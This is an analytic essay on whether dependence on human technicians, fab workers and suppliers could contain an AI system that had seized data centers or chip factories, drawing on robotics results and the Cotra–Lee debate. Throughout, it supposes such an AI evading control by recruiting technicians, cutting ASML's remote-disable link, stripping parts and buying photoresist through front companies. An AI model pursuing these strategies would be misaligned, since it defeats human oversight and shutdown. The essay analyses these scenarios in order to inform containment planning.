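Meta is testing repair robots. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) lists their tasks as swapping network cables, restarting servers, reseating parts and cutting power to equipment. Two robots with two arms each have worked on cables at Meta's campus in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025, according to tbreak, citing WIRED. A wheeled robot with one arm is reseating parts in trials in Ohio. People supervise the cabling robots, and the machines are slower than technicians. They need time to recharge, get stuck on floor cables and rely on people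 to open doors. One inspection robot can't tell a red warning light from a green one.

A Meta worker estimated that a successful cable-swapping robot could replace up to 80% of some technicians' work. That is one person's guess about a robot that does not yet work well, and the remaining 20% may include the hardest repairs. Microsoft expects specialised machines to do better than humanoids in data centers. It says its researchers have used one robot arm to move cables aside while another inserted a transceiver, but Data Center Dynamics reported that the researchers described their effort as being at the very start.

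New data centers could make the work easier for robots, with wider aisles, fewer loose cables and parts that slide out in one piece. Existing buildings would be harder to automate. The robots would also need repairs, so to operate without people, an AI system would have to keep a few robots to repair the others.

### Withholding chips or withholding repair

Denying an AI system new chips would limit its growth but shrink it only slowly. If it lost 3.3% of its chips a year, people would have to maintain the ban for about 21 years before half were gone. Even at 9%, it would take about seven years. The ban would help much more if people used those years to find and enter the captured sites.

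Denying repairs could take effect several times faster, and people could keep this up for a long time because it harms almost nobody outside the site. But a serious weakness is that an AI system with money might recruit a few dozen replacement technicians in weeks, as it might with mechanics for gas engines, long before the missing repairs crippled it. It could also strip parts from dead servers. These would supply plenty of memory and network cards but fewer large pumps and transformers, so a cutoff would have to cover those larger parts as well as labour.

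People who can keep technicians out of a building can usually also enter it and disconnect the power, which stops the chips immediately. Withholding repairs therefore matters most where they can't get in, for example because armed guards or another government protect the site. It remains more effective than withholding chips as long as people have to do the repairs. If the robots in Meta's trials become reliable enough to do most repairs, and to fix one another, people would have to cut off the supply of parts instead.

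## Automation in chip factories and supply chains

An AI system would need a working chip factory to keep growing without outside chip supplies. Machines already do most of the routine work in a modern chip factory, such as carrying wafers, scheduling jobs and looking for defects, but people maintain and repair the machines and change the manufacturing process. If these workers all left, production would probably stop within weeks. The South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix aim to have autonomous factories by 2030, but most results chipmakers have published so far concern inspection and analysis, not repair.

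### How a wafer becomes a chip

Chips start as quartz, a common mineral. Furnaces turn it into silicon, and chemical plants purify the silicon until it contains no more than about one foreign atom per billion. Wafer makers melt the silicon in a crucible, pull out a single large crystal, and slice and polish it into wafers, the 300-millimetre-wide discs that fabs buy.

The fab then builds up the circuits in layers. A typical layer goes through these steps:

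1. A machine deposits a thin film of metal, insulator or semiconductor on the wafer.
2. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a liquid that reacts to light.
3. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the photoresist, using a mask as a stencil.
4. A chemical developer washes away part of the photoresist and leaves the pattern behind.
5. An etching machine removes the film wherever the photoresist no longer covers it. For some layers, a different machine fires atoms into the exposed silicon to change how it conducts.
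6. Other machines strip off the remaining photoresist, then clean, polish and measure the wafer.

An advanced wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. After the last layer, test machines probe each chip and saws cut the wafer apart. A packaging factory then mounts the AI processor beside stacks of fast memory.

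Small errors add up over so many steps. If each of 1,000 steps independently left a chip intact 99.9% of the time, the share of working chips would be

0.999^1,000 = 37%.

At 99.99% per step, the overall yield would be 90%. Micron, a US memory-chip maker, warns that a flaw nobody catches until the test phase may have affected thousands of wafers. A fab therefore needs constant measurement and correction, and machines now do much of both.

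### What machines already do

In advanced fabs, machines carry the wafers instead of people. At Intel's Fab 52 in Arizona, robots on ceiling tracks move them in sealed carriers, according to ServeTheHome's *Intel Fab 52 in Chandler Arizona is Running 18A*. TSMC says in its annual report for 2025 that it is extending this kind of transport to connect separate fab areas and has developed a new carrier for its packaging plants.

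Software also decides which wafers go to which machine next. This scheduling is hard because a wafer returns to the same types of machine many times and some steps must follow others within hours. TSMC has added AI to its scheduling software to handle more of these decisions at once.

Each machine follows a recipe, a list of settings such as temperature, pressure and gas flow. Control software adjusts the recipe as conditions drift. TSMC also uses "virtual metrology", which estimates the result of a step from the machine's sensor readings, so it doesn't have to measure every wafer. Image-recognition software looks for defects, and other programs look for signs that a machine is about to fail. TSMC describes what these systems are for but not how often engineers have to override them.

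### What people still do

Plasma etchers show why maintenance is harder to automate. An etcher cuts patterns with electrically charged gas, which also coats the chamber with residue and wears away its parts. From time to time a technician must stop the machine, flush out any toxic gas, let in air and open the chamber. The technician replaces the worn parts, wipes down the walls and closes the lid. Pumps then restore the vacuum, and the technician checks for leaks and runs test wafers. A badly seated seal can ruin later wafers.

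According to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*, a typical fab has 1,200 production machines and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment. Suppose each production machine needed a service every two weeks, and each service took two people eight hours (both figures are invented). Routine maintenance would then require

1,200 × 26 × 2 × 8 ÷ 2,000 = 250 full-time people.

If all 250 left, half the machines would be overdue for service within a week. Some could keep running past their service dates, with a growing risk of defects. But a wafer has to pass through nearly every type of machine, so production would stop as soon as all the machines of any one essential type were out of service.

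People also restart fabs after disasters. When a strong earthquake hit Taiwan in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its machines running again within 10 hours. Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, lost power during the winter storm of February 2021 and took about six weeks to return to nearly normal production. Both companies still had their full workforces. TSMC is now developing a system to protect its automated transport from earthquakes and restart it sooner.

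Changing the process takes longer. An executive at the equipment maker TES said evaluating a new material typically takes six months to two years, partly because companies must find suitable machines and book time on them (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Inside SK hynix’s $655 million chip test bed*). Suppliers could run such tests in a planned cleanroom with 51 machines. The foundation that will operate it hopes to bring new technologies to market at least 30% faster, but has not explained how it reached that figure.

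### Equipment makers' engineers

Chipmakers rely on the companies that build their machines to install and help repair them. ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA make most of the advanced equipment, and they station engineers at or near their customers' fabs. ASML's EUV machines are especially demanding. A laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second to produce light, and tin gradually builds up on the mirror that collects the light, so engineers eventually have to replace the mirror.

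In October 2022, after the United States tightened its export controls, American equipment makers withdrew their staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese chipmaker. The company kept producing and later expanded with more Chinese equipment. This was only a partial test of what happens when suppliers' engineers leave, because the company still had its own experienced workforce and could turn to Chinese equipment makers. An AI system that had captured a fab might have neither, and it would have no local substitute for an EUV machine.

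ASML may not need to withdraw its engineers. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the company could remotely disable its EUV machines in Taiwan. An AI system in control of the fab would have a strong reason to cut that connection first. If it did, people would have to rely on withholding parts and service.

### Staff and labour per wafer

Chipmakers rarely publish staffing for individual fabs. Micron expects a wafer fab it is building in Singapore to create about 1,600 jobs, and a neighbouring factory that packages memory for AI chips to create another 1,400. The fab will cost about $24 billion over ten years and should produce its first wafers in the second half of 2028. Since a fab runs day and night, 1,600 people working 40 hours a week would put an average of

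1,600 × 40 ÷ 168 = 380 people

on duty at any moment. This fab will make memory for data storage, so an AI processor fab of the same size might need a different number. The jobs are also Micron's own, and outside service engineers would add to them.

TSMC's figures allow a rough estimate of labour per wafer. In 2025, 80,938 people completed one of its staff training courses, which is a fair proxy for its headcount. Its four largest fabs can process over 13 million wafers a year. If everyone worked 2,000 hours, that comes to

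80,938 × 2,000 ÷ 13,000,000 = 12.5 hours per wafer.

The true figure for fab work could be lower, because the headcount includes researchers, office staff and people at other fabs. But it could be higher, because the estimate leaves out contractors and assumes the fabs run at full capacity. An advanced wafer also takes far more work than one made with older technology.

Even so, each AI chip takes little labour to make. Each recent Nvidia GPU contains two large processor chips, and a wafer holds about 60 chips of that size. Assuming 40 of them work, the 500,000 GPUs in a 1 GW data center need 25,000 wafers, or about 156 person-years of work at TSMC's average labour per wafer. But an AI system would need more than 156 people to get its chips, because a fab needs specialists in every type of machine on every shift, even if it makes only a few wafers.

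Building a new fab takes many more people. Intel says a typical fab costs about $10 billion and takes 6,000 construction workers three to five years to build. Most of an AI system's existing chips would probably still work when the fab was finished, so people who banned chip sales to it would also have to keep it from building a fab. They should have plenty of warning, because a site with 6,000 workers is hard to hide.

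### Company plans and results so far

A factory described as "autonomous" may still employ people. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030* describes an earlier goal of fabs with no human labour. In March 2026, Samsung announced that all its plants would become "AI autonomous factories" by 2030. Financial News' *Samsung Electronics to Transform All Plants into AI Autonomous Factories by 2030* (2026) defines such a factory as one that actively applies AI across all its manufacturing processes, which could include a plant with thousands of workers.

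SK hynix announced its own 2030 target at an Nvidia conference the same month. Doh Seung-yong, its head of digital transformation, said new fabs take a long time to build, so the company also has to get more out of existing ones, The Korea Times (2026) reported. The plan aims to raise output, and it could succeed without removing everyone from the fabs.

| Company | Aim | Target date | Results or current use |
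|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | "AI autonomous factories" at all plants | 2030 | Software controls the evenness of plasma |
| SK hynix | Autonomous fab | 2030 | Over 50% less time on maintenance and defect-analysis tasks, by its own account |
| TSMC | Turn automated factories into "intelligent" ones | Undated | AI helps with scheduling and defect detection |
| Intel | Fully AI-automated factories | Undated | Robots inspect equipment |
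| Micron | Robotics and AI in its new Singapore fab | First wafers in 2028 | None yet |
| GlobalFoundries | Trial of a humanoid robot | Early 2027 | Two four-legged robots have done over 90,000 inspections |

The SK hynix result is the most interesting because it concerns maintenance. 김 (2026) reports in *SK하이닉스, 2030년 '자율형 팹' 구축 선언…'생산·제조 혁신' 추진* that the company fed engineers' experience and judgment into software that helps with maintenance and fault analysis. This reduced the time spent on these tasks, but the company did not say how many people it still needs. It plans to use robots to deliver parts, handle chemicals and help maintain machines.

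Both Korean companies are also building digital twins, detailed simulations of their fabs in which they can test changes without stopping production. Buntz (2026) reports in *SK Telecom puts SK hynix fabs into an NVIDIA Omniverse twin* that SK Telecom has built a twin of SK hynix's fabs and that commercial use will follow in stages. TSMC uses a similar simulation to compare machine layouts. Samsung and NVIDIA plan to use more than 50,000 GPUs to analyse data from Samsung's factories, partly to predict when machines will need maintenance. Technicians would still have to open the machines, though better predictions would help them choose when.

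### Robots inside fabs

Most robots on trial in fabs inspect equipment. GlobalFoundries, a US chipmaker, has used the four-legged robot Spot in Vermont for more than four years. Two more covered nearly 900 kilometres in the support-equipment areas of its Singapore fab between April and November 2026 and succeeded in 99% of their missions, according to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* (2026). Intel uses similar robots with thermal cameras to spot overheating (Intel, 2025). At four of its assembly and test factories, another type of robot checks the thousands of tiny pins that connect chips to test equipment.

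A 1% failure rate matters little in inspections because the robot can repeat a missed one on its next round. It would matter much more in repairs, where a mistake can leave a machine out of service. GlobalFoundries will test Boston Dynamics' Atlas in early 2027 and start to learn which physical tasks a humanoid can do.

Specialised maintenance robots are further along. Lam Research launched Dextro in 2024 to install, fasten and clean parts that wear out. It takes over precise, repetitive work, but a technician still moves it from one machine to the next.

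Samsung may develop something similar. On 1 September 2026 it set up a permanent team to build robots for its fabs, and maintenance is likely to be the robots' first job. Maintenance still depends heavily on engineers, according to *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026). The team is still mapping routes, marking out work areas and deciding how to store parts, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants*. Parts and procedures differ from machine to machine, so Samsung must standardise the work before robots can do it. An industry group in South Korea has been writing common standards for maintenance robots since at least 2024 (described in Shim, *Introducing the Korea Autonomous Fab Working Group*).

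An industry source told the newspaper that fabs should be easier to automate than the unstructured places where general-purpose humanoids have to work, because fabs have fixed routes and equipment, which is a good reason to expect steady progress. But Samsung is still collecting data and defining procedures four years before its deadline, so a fab that needs no human repairs by 2030 looks unlikely.

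Robots will also create new repair work. An advertisement on IdahoWorks, a state job site, is for an engineer to keep a factory's overhead transport, mobile robots and robot dogs running, along with "future humanoid robotic solutions".

Partial automation could still weaken human control by letting a captured fab run longer without people. Suppose robots do all the routine maintenance, each of 1,200 machines breaks down once a month, and robots can fix 95% of the breakdowns (all invented figures). People would then make only 60 repairs a month, or about two a day. If they left, the fab would lose about 5% of its working machines each month and half of them in a little over 13 months. It could stop sooner if it ran short of one essential type of machine. With today's methods, the same fab would stop within weeks. An AI system could use the extra months to recruit repair staff or train its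 robots to fix the remaining faults.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Besides manual labor, fab workers contribute tacit knowledge, meaning skills and facts that nobody has fully written down. Cotra and Lee disagree about how far this knowledge would protect human control.

Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details about particular machines, such as which settings prevent a certain problem. An AI system that had read every textbook would still lack that knowledge.

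Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI systems on this work, because automating it is profitable. She also replies that AI systems may learn well enough to work out unfamiliar tasks from textbooks and experiments, doing them badly at first and then improving.

Lee questions the profit motive for further automation. He expects that companies have already automated most routine fab work, and he doubts that replacing the remaining people would make a fab run dramatically faster. Cotra answers that the main gain would come from building more fabs. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can supply, and a shortage of trained people makes it harder to expand in new countries. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable and that companies will push for this automation, but he suspects that the hardest part of moving chipmaking abroad is transferring the experts' unwritten knowledge.

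Intel's history supports Lee's view that much of this knowledge is hard to write down. Under its Copy Exactly policy, Intel built new fabs to duplicate successful ones, down to details with no known effect on the chips, because engineers could not be sure which details mattered. Samsung has a smaller version of the same problem, since it now has to standardise machines that differ from one another.

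Some evidence also supports Cotra's view. SK hynix is turning its engineers' judgment into software, and TSMC says simple programming tools let it turn years of manufacturing experience into standard procedures. Each such project reduces the knowledge held only in people's heads. But companies record what ordinary production needs, and may leave out rare faults that an experienced engineer would recognise.

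TSMC's first Arizona fab shows that experts can pass on tacit knowledge to a new site within a few years. Construction began in 2021. A shortage of workers who could install the equipment delayed the project, and TSMC sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. Production started in late 2024, with yields (the share of working chips) comparable to those in Taiwan. In Lee's scenario no experts would be available, so restarting production would take longer than starting it in Arizona or recovering from the power cut in Austin.

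The time it takes to make a chip also limits how fast an AI system could learn by trial and error. If a mistake in an early step shows up only in the finished chip, the system has to wait about three months for each result, so it could run only about 40 such trials in a row in ten years. But it could run many experiments in parallel and test short sequences of steps in days. Old recipes and sensor records would also narrow the search. A capable AI system with intact machines could therefore easily need years, though decades seems too high an estimate.

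The timing of a cutoff matters more than either side's general argument. If fab workers stopped cooperating today, the fabs would lose essential knowledge. If companies had first spent years training AI systems on fab work, the fabs would mainly lose the workers' physical labor, and an AI system could direct less experienced people to do it. TSMC already lets remote teams work together through wearable devices, which would make it easier for an AI system to direct people this way.

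### Beyond the fab

Automating a fab does not automate its suppliers. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that companies have less incentive to train AI systems on the many obscure jobs upstream. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over most of these jobs. Lee expects cheaper specialised machines to do some of them and people to keep doing the rest.

| Link | Degree of automation | Work that still needs people |
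|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | High in operation, low in assembly | Installing, aligning and repairing them |
| Industrial gases | High; some plants run remotely | Repairs, connecting cylinders and tankers |
| Photoresist and other chemicals | High for mixing and purifying | Cleaning vessels, changing filters, checking samples |
| High-purity quartz | Moderate in processing, low in mining | Blasting, digging and repairs |
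| Large metal mines | High at a few sites, low at most | Placing explosives, repairing machines |
| Container ports | High at a minority of terminals | Securing containers on ships |
| Trucks | Driverless on a few routes | Loading, coupling trailers, roadside repairs |
| Warehouses | High for moving goods in the largest ones | Unloading trucks, handling awkward items, clearing jams |

Chip production depends heavily on one place for high-purity quartz. Ordinary quartz is plentiful, but the crucibles that hold molten silicon need an unusually pure kind, most of which comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped the mines in September 2024, but the larger producer restarted about two weeks later, and chip production continued. Withholding this quartz would take much longer to affect a fab, because wafer and crucible makers hold stocks.

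Mining also shows how much work automation can leave to people. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile, where someone would have to be on site to do whatever the robots couldn't. Chile's Gabriela Mistral copper mine has used driverless trucks since 2008 but still needs workers to maintain them and to prepare the blasts that break up the rock. In Australia, Rio Tinto's staff in Perth oversee driverless trucks and trains about 1,500 kilometres away, but repair crews have to be on site.

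The freight jobs still done by people are often ones that people find easy. An automated port can move a container from ship to yard with almost no drivers, but dockworkers usually fasten and release the metal rods and locks that hold containers on deck. Aurora began driverless truck runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025, then put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request. Amazon had more than a million warehouse robots by mid-2025 but still employed people to handle items the robots couldn't.

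Some of these gaps would matter more to an AI system than others. Finished chips are light enough to transport by air, and a few helpers could drive them from an airport. Replacing a mine's repair crew is harder because the crew has to live near the mine and know its machines. Lee adds that such tasks are spread around the world, so an AI system could not gather all the workers it needs in one territory.

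### Few operators and no suppliers

A fab that replaced all its staff with robots would still depend on deliveries from other companies. TSMC lists five main suppliers for each of five groups of materials: wafers, chemicals, lithographic materials, gases and polishing supplies. Three companies accounted for 55% of its procurement spending in 2025.

Some automation may even make a fab more dependent on its suppliers. SK hynix expects its new logistics and maintenance systems to cut its stock of parts by about 30%. A hypothetical fab with a 90-day supply would then have 63 days' worth. People who cut off its parts would see an effect almost a month sooner, even though they would have fewer workers inside the fab to call on.

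Suppliers could also cut off one captured fab more easily than the whole industry. They could keep supplying other fabs, so the cutoff would do little harm to the public and people could keep it up for years. If the captured fab had three months of photoresist and its helpers had to find and test a substitute, it would run out first, because a new material takes six months to two years, according to TES. Stockpiling more would be of limited help, because photoresist usually keeps for only months to about a year.

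Past shortages suggest that chipmakers can often adapt before their supplies run out. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other materials to South Korea. Samsung and SK hynix found other sources, Japan still licensed some shipments, and production continued. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shut down plants that supplied about half the world's chip-grade neon, a gas used in lithography lasers. Chipmakers coped by using stockpiles, recycling neon and buying from other suppliers. But in both cases chipmakers could buy openly, with help from suppliers and governments. People trying to contain an AI system would try to stop such purchases.

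Humans would struggle to stop every shipment of photoresist to an automated chip factory. Assuming each wafer needs 80 coats at 2 millilitres a coat, the 25,000 wafers for a 1 GW data center would use about 4,000 litres, which would fit in one refrigerated truck. Someone helping the AI could use a front company to buy a photoresist that has already been tested, which would avoid the long evaluation.

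EUV machines and their parts are much easier to control because one company makes them and sells them to few customers. Even a complete cutoff might not end chip production. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has made fairly advanced chips without EUV by using older lithography machines and more manufacturing steps. An AI system could do the same if it kept those machines running, but its chips would perform less computation per watt, and it would need more wafers, materials and repairs to reach the same computing power.

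## What general-purpose robots can do

To do without human repair workers, an AI system would need robots that can open a machine, replace a worn part and close it again. The best robots now succeed at least about 90% of the time at some practised tasks, such as making espresso, but much less often at unfamiliar ones. Today's robots could take over inspections and simple handling in power plants, data centers and fabs, but few of the repairs.

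### How robots learn

Older industrial robots repeat movements that engineers programmed. Most new general-purpose robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers start with a model that has learned from images and text on the internet, so it can recognise a mug or a toaster. They then train it on recordings of people operating robots by remote control, which pair the camera images with the operator's movements.

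*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this kind from the US company Physical Intelligence. A planning model breaks an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into steps such as "open the fridge door". An image generator then produces a picture of how the scene should look after the step. The control model uses the step and the picture to output 50 small movements, about a second's worth on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 to 25 of them before switching to a new set.

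Recordings take a lot of human time to make, so developers also train on videos of people doing tasks. *ZimaBlue* (2026) argues that most current models can identify what to do but have no explicit way to predict how a scene will change as the robot acts. This matters most for new physical skills and tasks that involve a lot of contact. *ZimaBlue* tries to address this by training on video first.

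Robots can also practise by trial and error in simulation, where mistakes break nothing. The British company Humanoid used simulation to design and train its wheeled HMND 01 Alpha robot. It developed the hardware in seven months instead of the usual 18 to 24, according to Verdict's *Siemens trials Nvidia-powered humanoid robot for factory logistics*. But simulators reproduce walking better than the handling of cloth, liquids or tight connectors.

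On long tasks, a robot may skip a step, repeat one, or carry on after a failure it hasn't detected. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a remedy in which a language model keeps a written record of progress and gives the control model one step at a time. The robots in its tests skipped fewer steps and recovered from some simple failures.

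A robot that only copies people can at best match their demonstrations. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, therefore had an earlier Physical Intelligence model practise on real robots. The robot attempts a task, sometimes with an operator stepping in to correct it, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A second model learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is finished. For any stretch of movement, the developers can then calculate

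steps saved = predicted steps before − steps taken − predicted steps after.

Suppose the second model predicts that a task will take 100 more steps. If the robot takes 50 steps and the model then predicts 30 more, the robot has saved 20. The control model trains on both good and bad movements, labeled as such, and the developers then ask it for good ones. On espresso and mixed-laundry tasks, this training more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

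The robots made 1,920 practice attempts at assembling boxes, in two rounds. If each took ten minutes, the time limit for a success, one robot running day and night could complete them in 320 hours, or less than two weeks. An AI system with robots and practice equipment could therefore learn a common task quickly. Rare repairs would be much harder to practise, because the system would need hundreds of broken machines or a very good simulation of them.

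### Test results

In the espresso test, the robot had 200 seconds to grind the beans, press the grounds, lock the filter holder into the machine, make a double shot and serve it. Dropping the holder or spilling the coffee counted as a failure. The robot succeeded around 90% of the time or more at this task, box assembly and simple laundry, but less often with a button-up shirt. It also made espresso for 13 hours straight. Most failures in box assembly happened because the robot ran out of time, which would matter less to an AI system that could allow more time.

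The newer π0.7 model often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, without extra training for each one. On new tasks, or familiar tasks with a new robot, it succeeds 60% to 80% of the time. For longer unfamiliar tasks, a person can coach it in words. Ai and colleagues talked a robot through putting a sweet potato in an air fryer, then used such instructions to train a planning model that did about as well without the coach. A capable AI system might also be able to do the coaching. The researchers acknowledge that their dataset is too large for them to be sure which tasks are new, and they were testing their own company's model.

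*RoboChallenge* (2025) tests models from several developers on real robots. Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 came first, with an average success rate of 43.7%. It put shoes on a rack in 90% of attempts but failed every attempt to make a sandwich. It plugged in a network cable in only 20% of attempts, although its partial-credit score of 65 suggests that it often completed most of the task. This task is the most relevant to data centers, where technicians do it every day.

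Models have improved since then. *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) reports an average success rate of 78.8% on four real-robot tasks, compared with 65.0% for π0.5. On RoboCasa365, a simulated set of household tasks, the model succeeded at 80.8% of familiar single-step tasks and 60.0% of familiar multi-step tasks, but only 30.6% of unfamiliar multi-step tasks. Most repairs have many steps, and many repairs would be unfamiliar to robots that had not been trained on them.

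These tests are also too small to measure the reliability a power plant would need. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), for example, reports 92.5% success on short tasks with one arm, but its robot attempted each task only ten times. If a robot succeeds nine times out of ten, its true success rate could plausibly be from 56% to over 99%. To be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, testers would need about 300 successes in a row.

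### The dispute over minds and bodies

Researchers disagree about whether software or hardware is holding robots back. The answer affects how quickly robots could replace repair workers, because a company can copy better software to all its robots overnight but has to manufacture better hands.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that most companies are collecting the wrong data to teach humanoid robots dexterity. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip, and muscles also sense force. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because people had already found good ways to record and process them. Nobody has a comparable way to record and replay touch, so a robot trained on video lacks much of the information that guides a human hand. Brooks adds that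 nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry. He expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. His own company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investment.

Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, but she did light the match. The experiment shows that touch helps a great deal. However, she could still feel forces through her muscles and the rest of her hand, so she was better off than a robot that relied on cameras alone.

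Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, replies that hardware is not the bottleneck. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also built undersea structures and performed surgery by remote control. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. On this view, simple grippers can do skilled work if a capable mind controls them. But a split hook is attached to a human arm that feels weight and resistance, so remote manipulators are a closer comparison to robots.

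Cotra and Lee disagree in a similar way in their debate. Cotra leans towards the view that robots are limited more by cognition than by hardware, as she thinks self-driving cars were. If she is right, better AI models could make existing robots useful. But she would want to know whether a company could build a great robot hand for $100 million, or whether nobody knows how. Lee thinks today's humanoid robots are far worse than people at handling objects, particularly at applying the right amount of force.

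Physical Intelligence's robots provide some evidence for Cotra and Binder's view. The robots have two-fingered grippers, and their models receive camera images and joint positions but no touch readings. Even so, the robots can lock a filter holder into an espresso machine, which takes some force. Folding laundry is weaker evidence, because Brooks accepts that a robot can fold towels by opening and closing its hands with a precision of one to three centimetres. Inserting a network plug requires much more precise alignment, so the poor results on that task are what one would expect from his argument.

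Ai and colleagues also compared their model with people using the same hardware. They asked ten expert operators, who had an average of 375 hours' experience, to fold a shirt with a pair of heavy robot arms. None had tried this task with those arms before. The model succeeded 80% of the time, roughly matching the operators' 80.6%. The operators might well have improved with practice, so the result does not show how much these arms could do under better control.

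Engineers could also change the work to suit the robots. Lee suggests that robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if machines had bigger knobs, and Binder proposes mounting tools directly on the robot's arm. But an AI system that captured an existing fab would have to work with the seals, screws and connectors already there, and Brooks's objection is still strong for those.

Lee's other objection is that robots wear out. He describes a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repair after a few days. A human body can work for decades and heals from minor injuries. A robot can get around short battery life by swapping batteries or drawing power from a cable. Wear is harder to deal with, because a robot whose elbow motor fails every week needs a steady supply of motors and somebody to fit them. Lee concedes that an AI system could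 cope with weekly breakdowns if it needed only a thousand robots, but he thinks it would need far more.

### Reliability in factories

Several companies have put humanoids to work in factories, and their reports say more about output than about breakdowns.

| Robot | Work | Running time | Success rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 | Loading metal parts at BMW | Over 1,250 hours | Unpublished; target over 99% | About 72 parts an hour |
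| Leju Kuavo | Loading bearing parts | About 1,000 hours | Over 98% | 35–40 seconds a part |
| HMND 01 Alpha | Moving containers at Siemens | Over 8 hours continuously | Over 90% | 60 moves an hour |
| UBTech Walker S2 | Moving parts, stacking boxes | Unpublished | Unpublished | 30–50% of a person's output |

The BMW pilot lasted 11 months. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* says the company aimed for no human interventions during a shift. It reports "minimal hardware failures", with the forearm failing most often, but gives no count. Assembly Magazine confirms that Figure did not share data on how well the robots met their targets. BMW said the move from laboratory to production line was faster than expected, according to The Truth About Cars' *BMW Expands Implementation Of Humanoid Robots*.

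Figure reports that the robot loaded 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours. At three parts per cycle, that is 30,000 cycles, or roughly one every 150 seconds, compared with the required 84. Some of the difference could be time spent waiting for the production line. The robot did only this one job, in an area that BMW had prepared for it.

The Leju robots at ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. ZhaoFeng has adapted 15 robots to 15 workstations, so if the 1,000 hours covers all of them, each has run for only about 67 hours in a year. A 2% failure rate over 60,000 parts would mean 1,200 failures, or more than one an hour. City News Service reports that the time between breakdowns meets the required standard, but doesn't give a number or say how often people have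 to step in.

Neither the Siemens trial nor UBTech's public figures fill this gap. At a 90% success rate, the Siemens robot could fail six times an hour. Jacobs's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* reports that UBTech's Walker S2 needs a person to change its hands for different tasks. The Chinese robot maker AGIBOT proposed a better measure in October 2026. PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* explains that the measure multiplies the number of active robots by their autonomous working hours and by their output relative to a benchmark. The result would show how much useful work the robots do, but customers would still need separate figures for breakdowns and interventions.

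### Why most humanoids go to research and display

Most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because most of the robots can't yet do much useful work, according to Denain and Rivière of Epoch AI in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026). A research group can study walking or train control models with a robot that would be too slow for a factory. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, which many laboratories can afford.

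A Gartner analyst quoted in TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* says that people who watch a humanoid robot dance assume it has other skills. Another analyst says that performance "falls apart rapidly" on tasks the robots have not been trained for.

Factories usually have better options than humanoids. ZhaoFeng's robots take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15 and a fixed robot arm can take as little as 10. Humanoids make more sense where products change often or where rebuilding an old factory around fixed arms would cost too much. Even there, no carmaker had publicly documented that its humanoids paid for themselves, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Czech report on the industry. Most Chinese deployments are state-funded pilots or tests. These deployments also give manufacturers data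 for training better models, so a robot that loses money may still be worth deploying.

### Jobs robots could take over

Mistakes matter much more in repairs than in inspections, because a robot can repeat an inspection. If a robot got each step right 95% of the time and couldn't correct its mistakes, it would complete a ten-step repair only about 60% of the time. The table gives a judgement for each type of site on that basis.

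| Site | Feasible with today's robots | Plausible with more training or redesigned equipment | Still needs people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants | Inspection rounds, reading gauges | Changing filters, taking oil samples | Overhauling engines, repairing high-voltage equipment |
| Data centers | Patrols, pressing restart buttons | Swapping cables, disks and server trays | Replacing pumps, pipes and power equipment |
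| Fabs | Inspections, delivering parts | Routine part changes by specialised robots | Cleaning etching chambers, fixing unusual faults |

Data centers will probably move furthest toward robot maintenance by 2030. They contain thousands of identical parts, so robots could get plenty of practice, and a failed cable swap usually affects only a few servers. If robots could fix 80% of the hardware interruptions at a 1 GW site without causing further damage, the site would need about 8 technicians for these repairs instead of 40. Large pumps and electrical equipment break less often and vary more, so robots would have fewer chances to learn to repair them.

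Robots will take longer to do the work in fabs and power plants. City News Service does not expect humanoids to weld or assemble wiring in car factories for at least another eight years, and overhauling a gas engine or a chip etcher is harder than much of that work.

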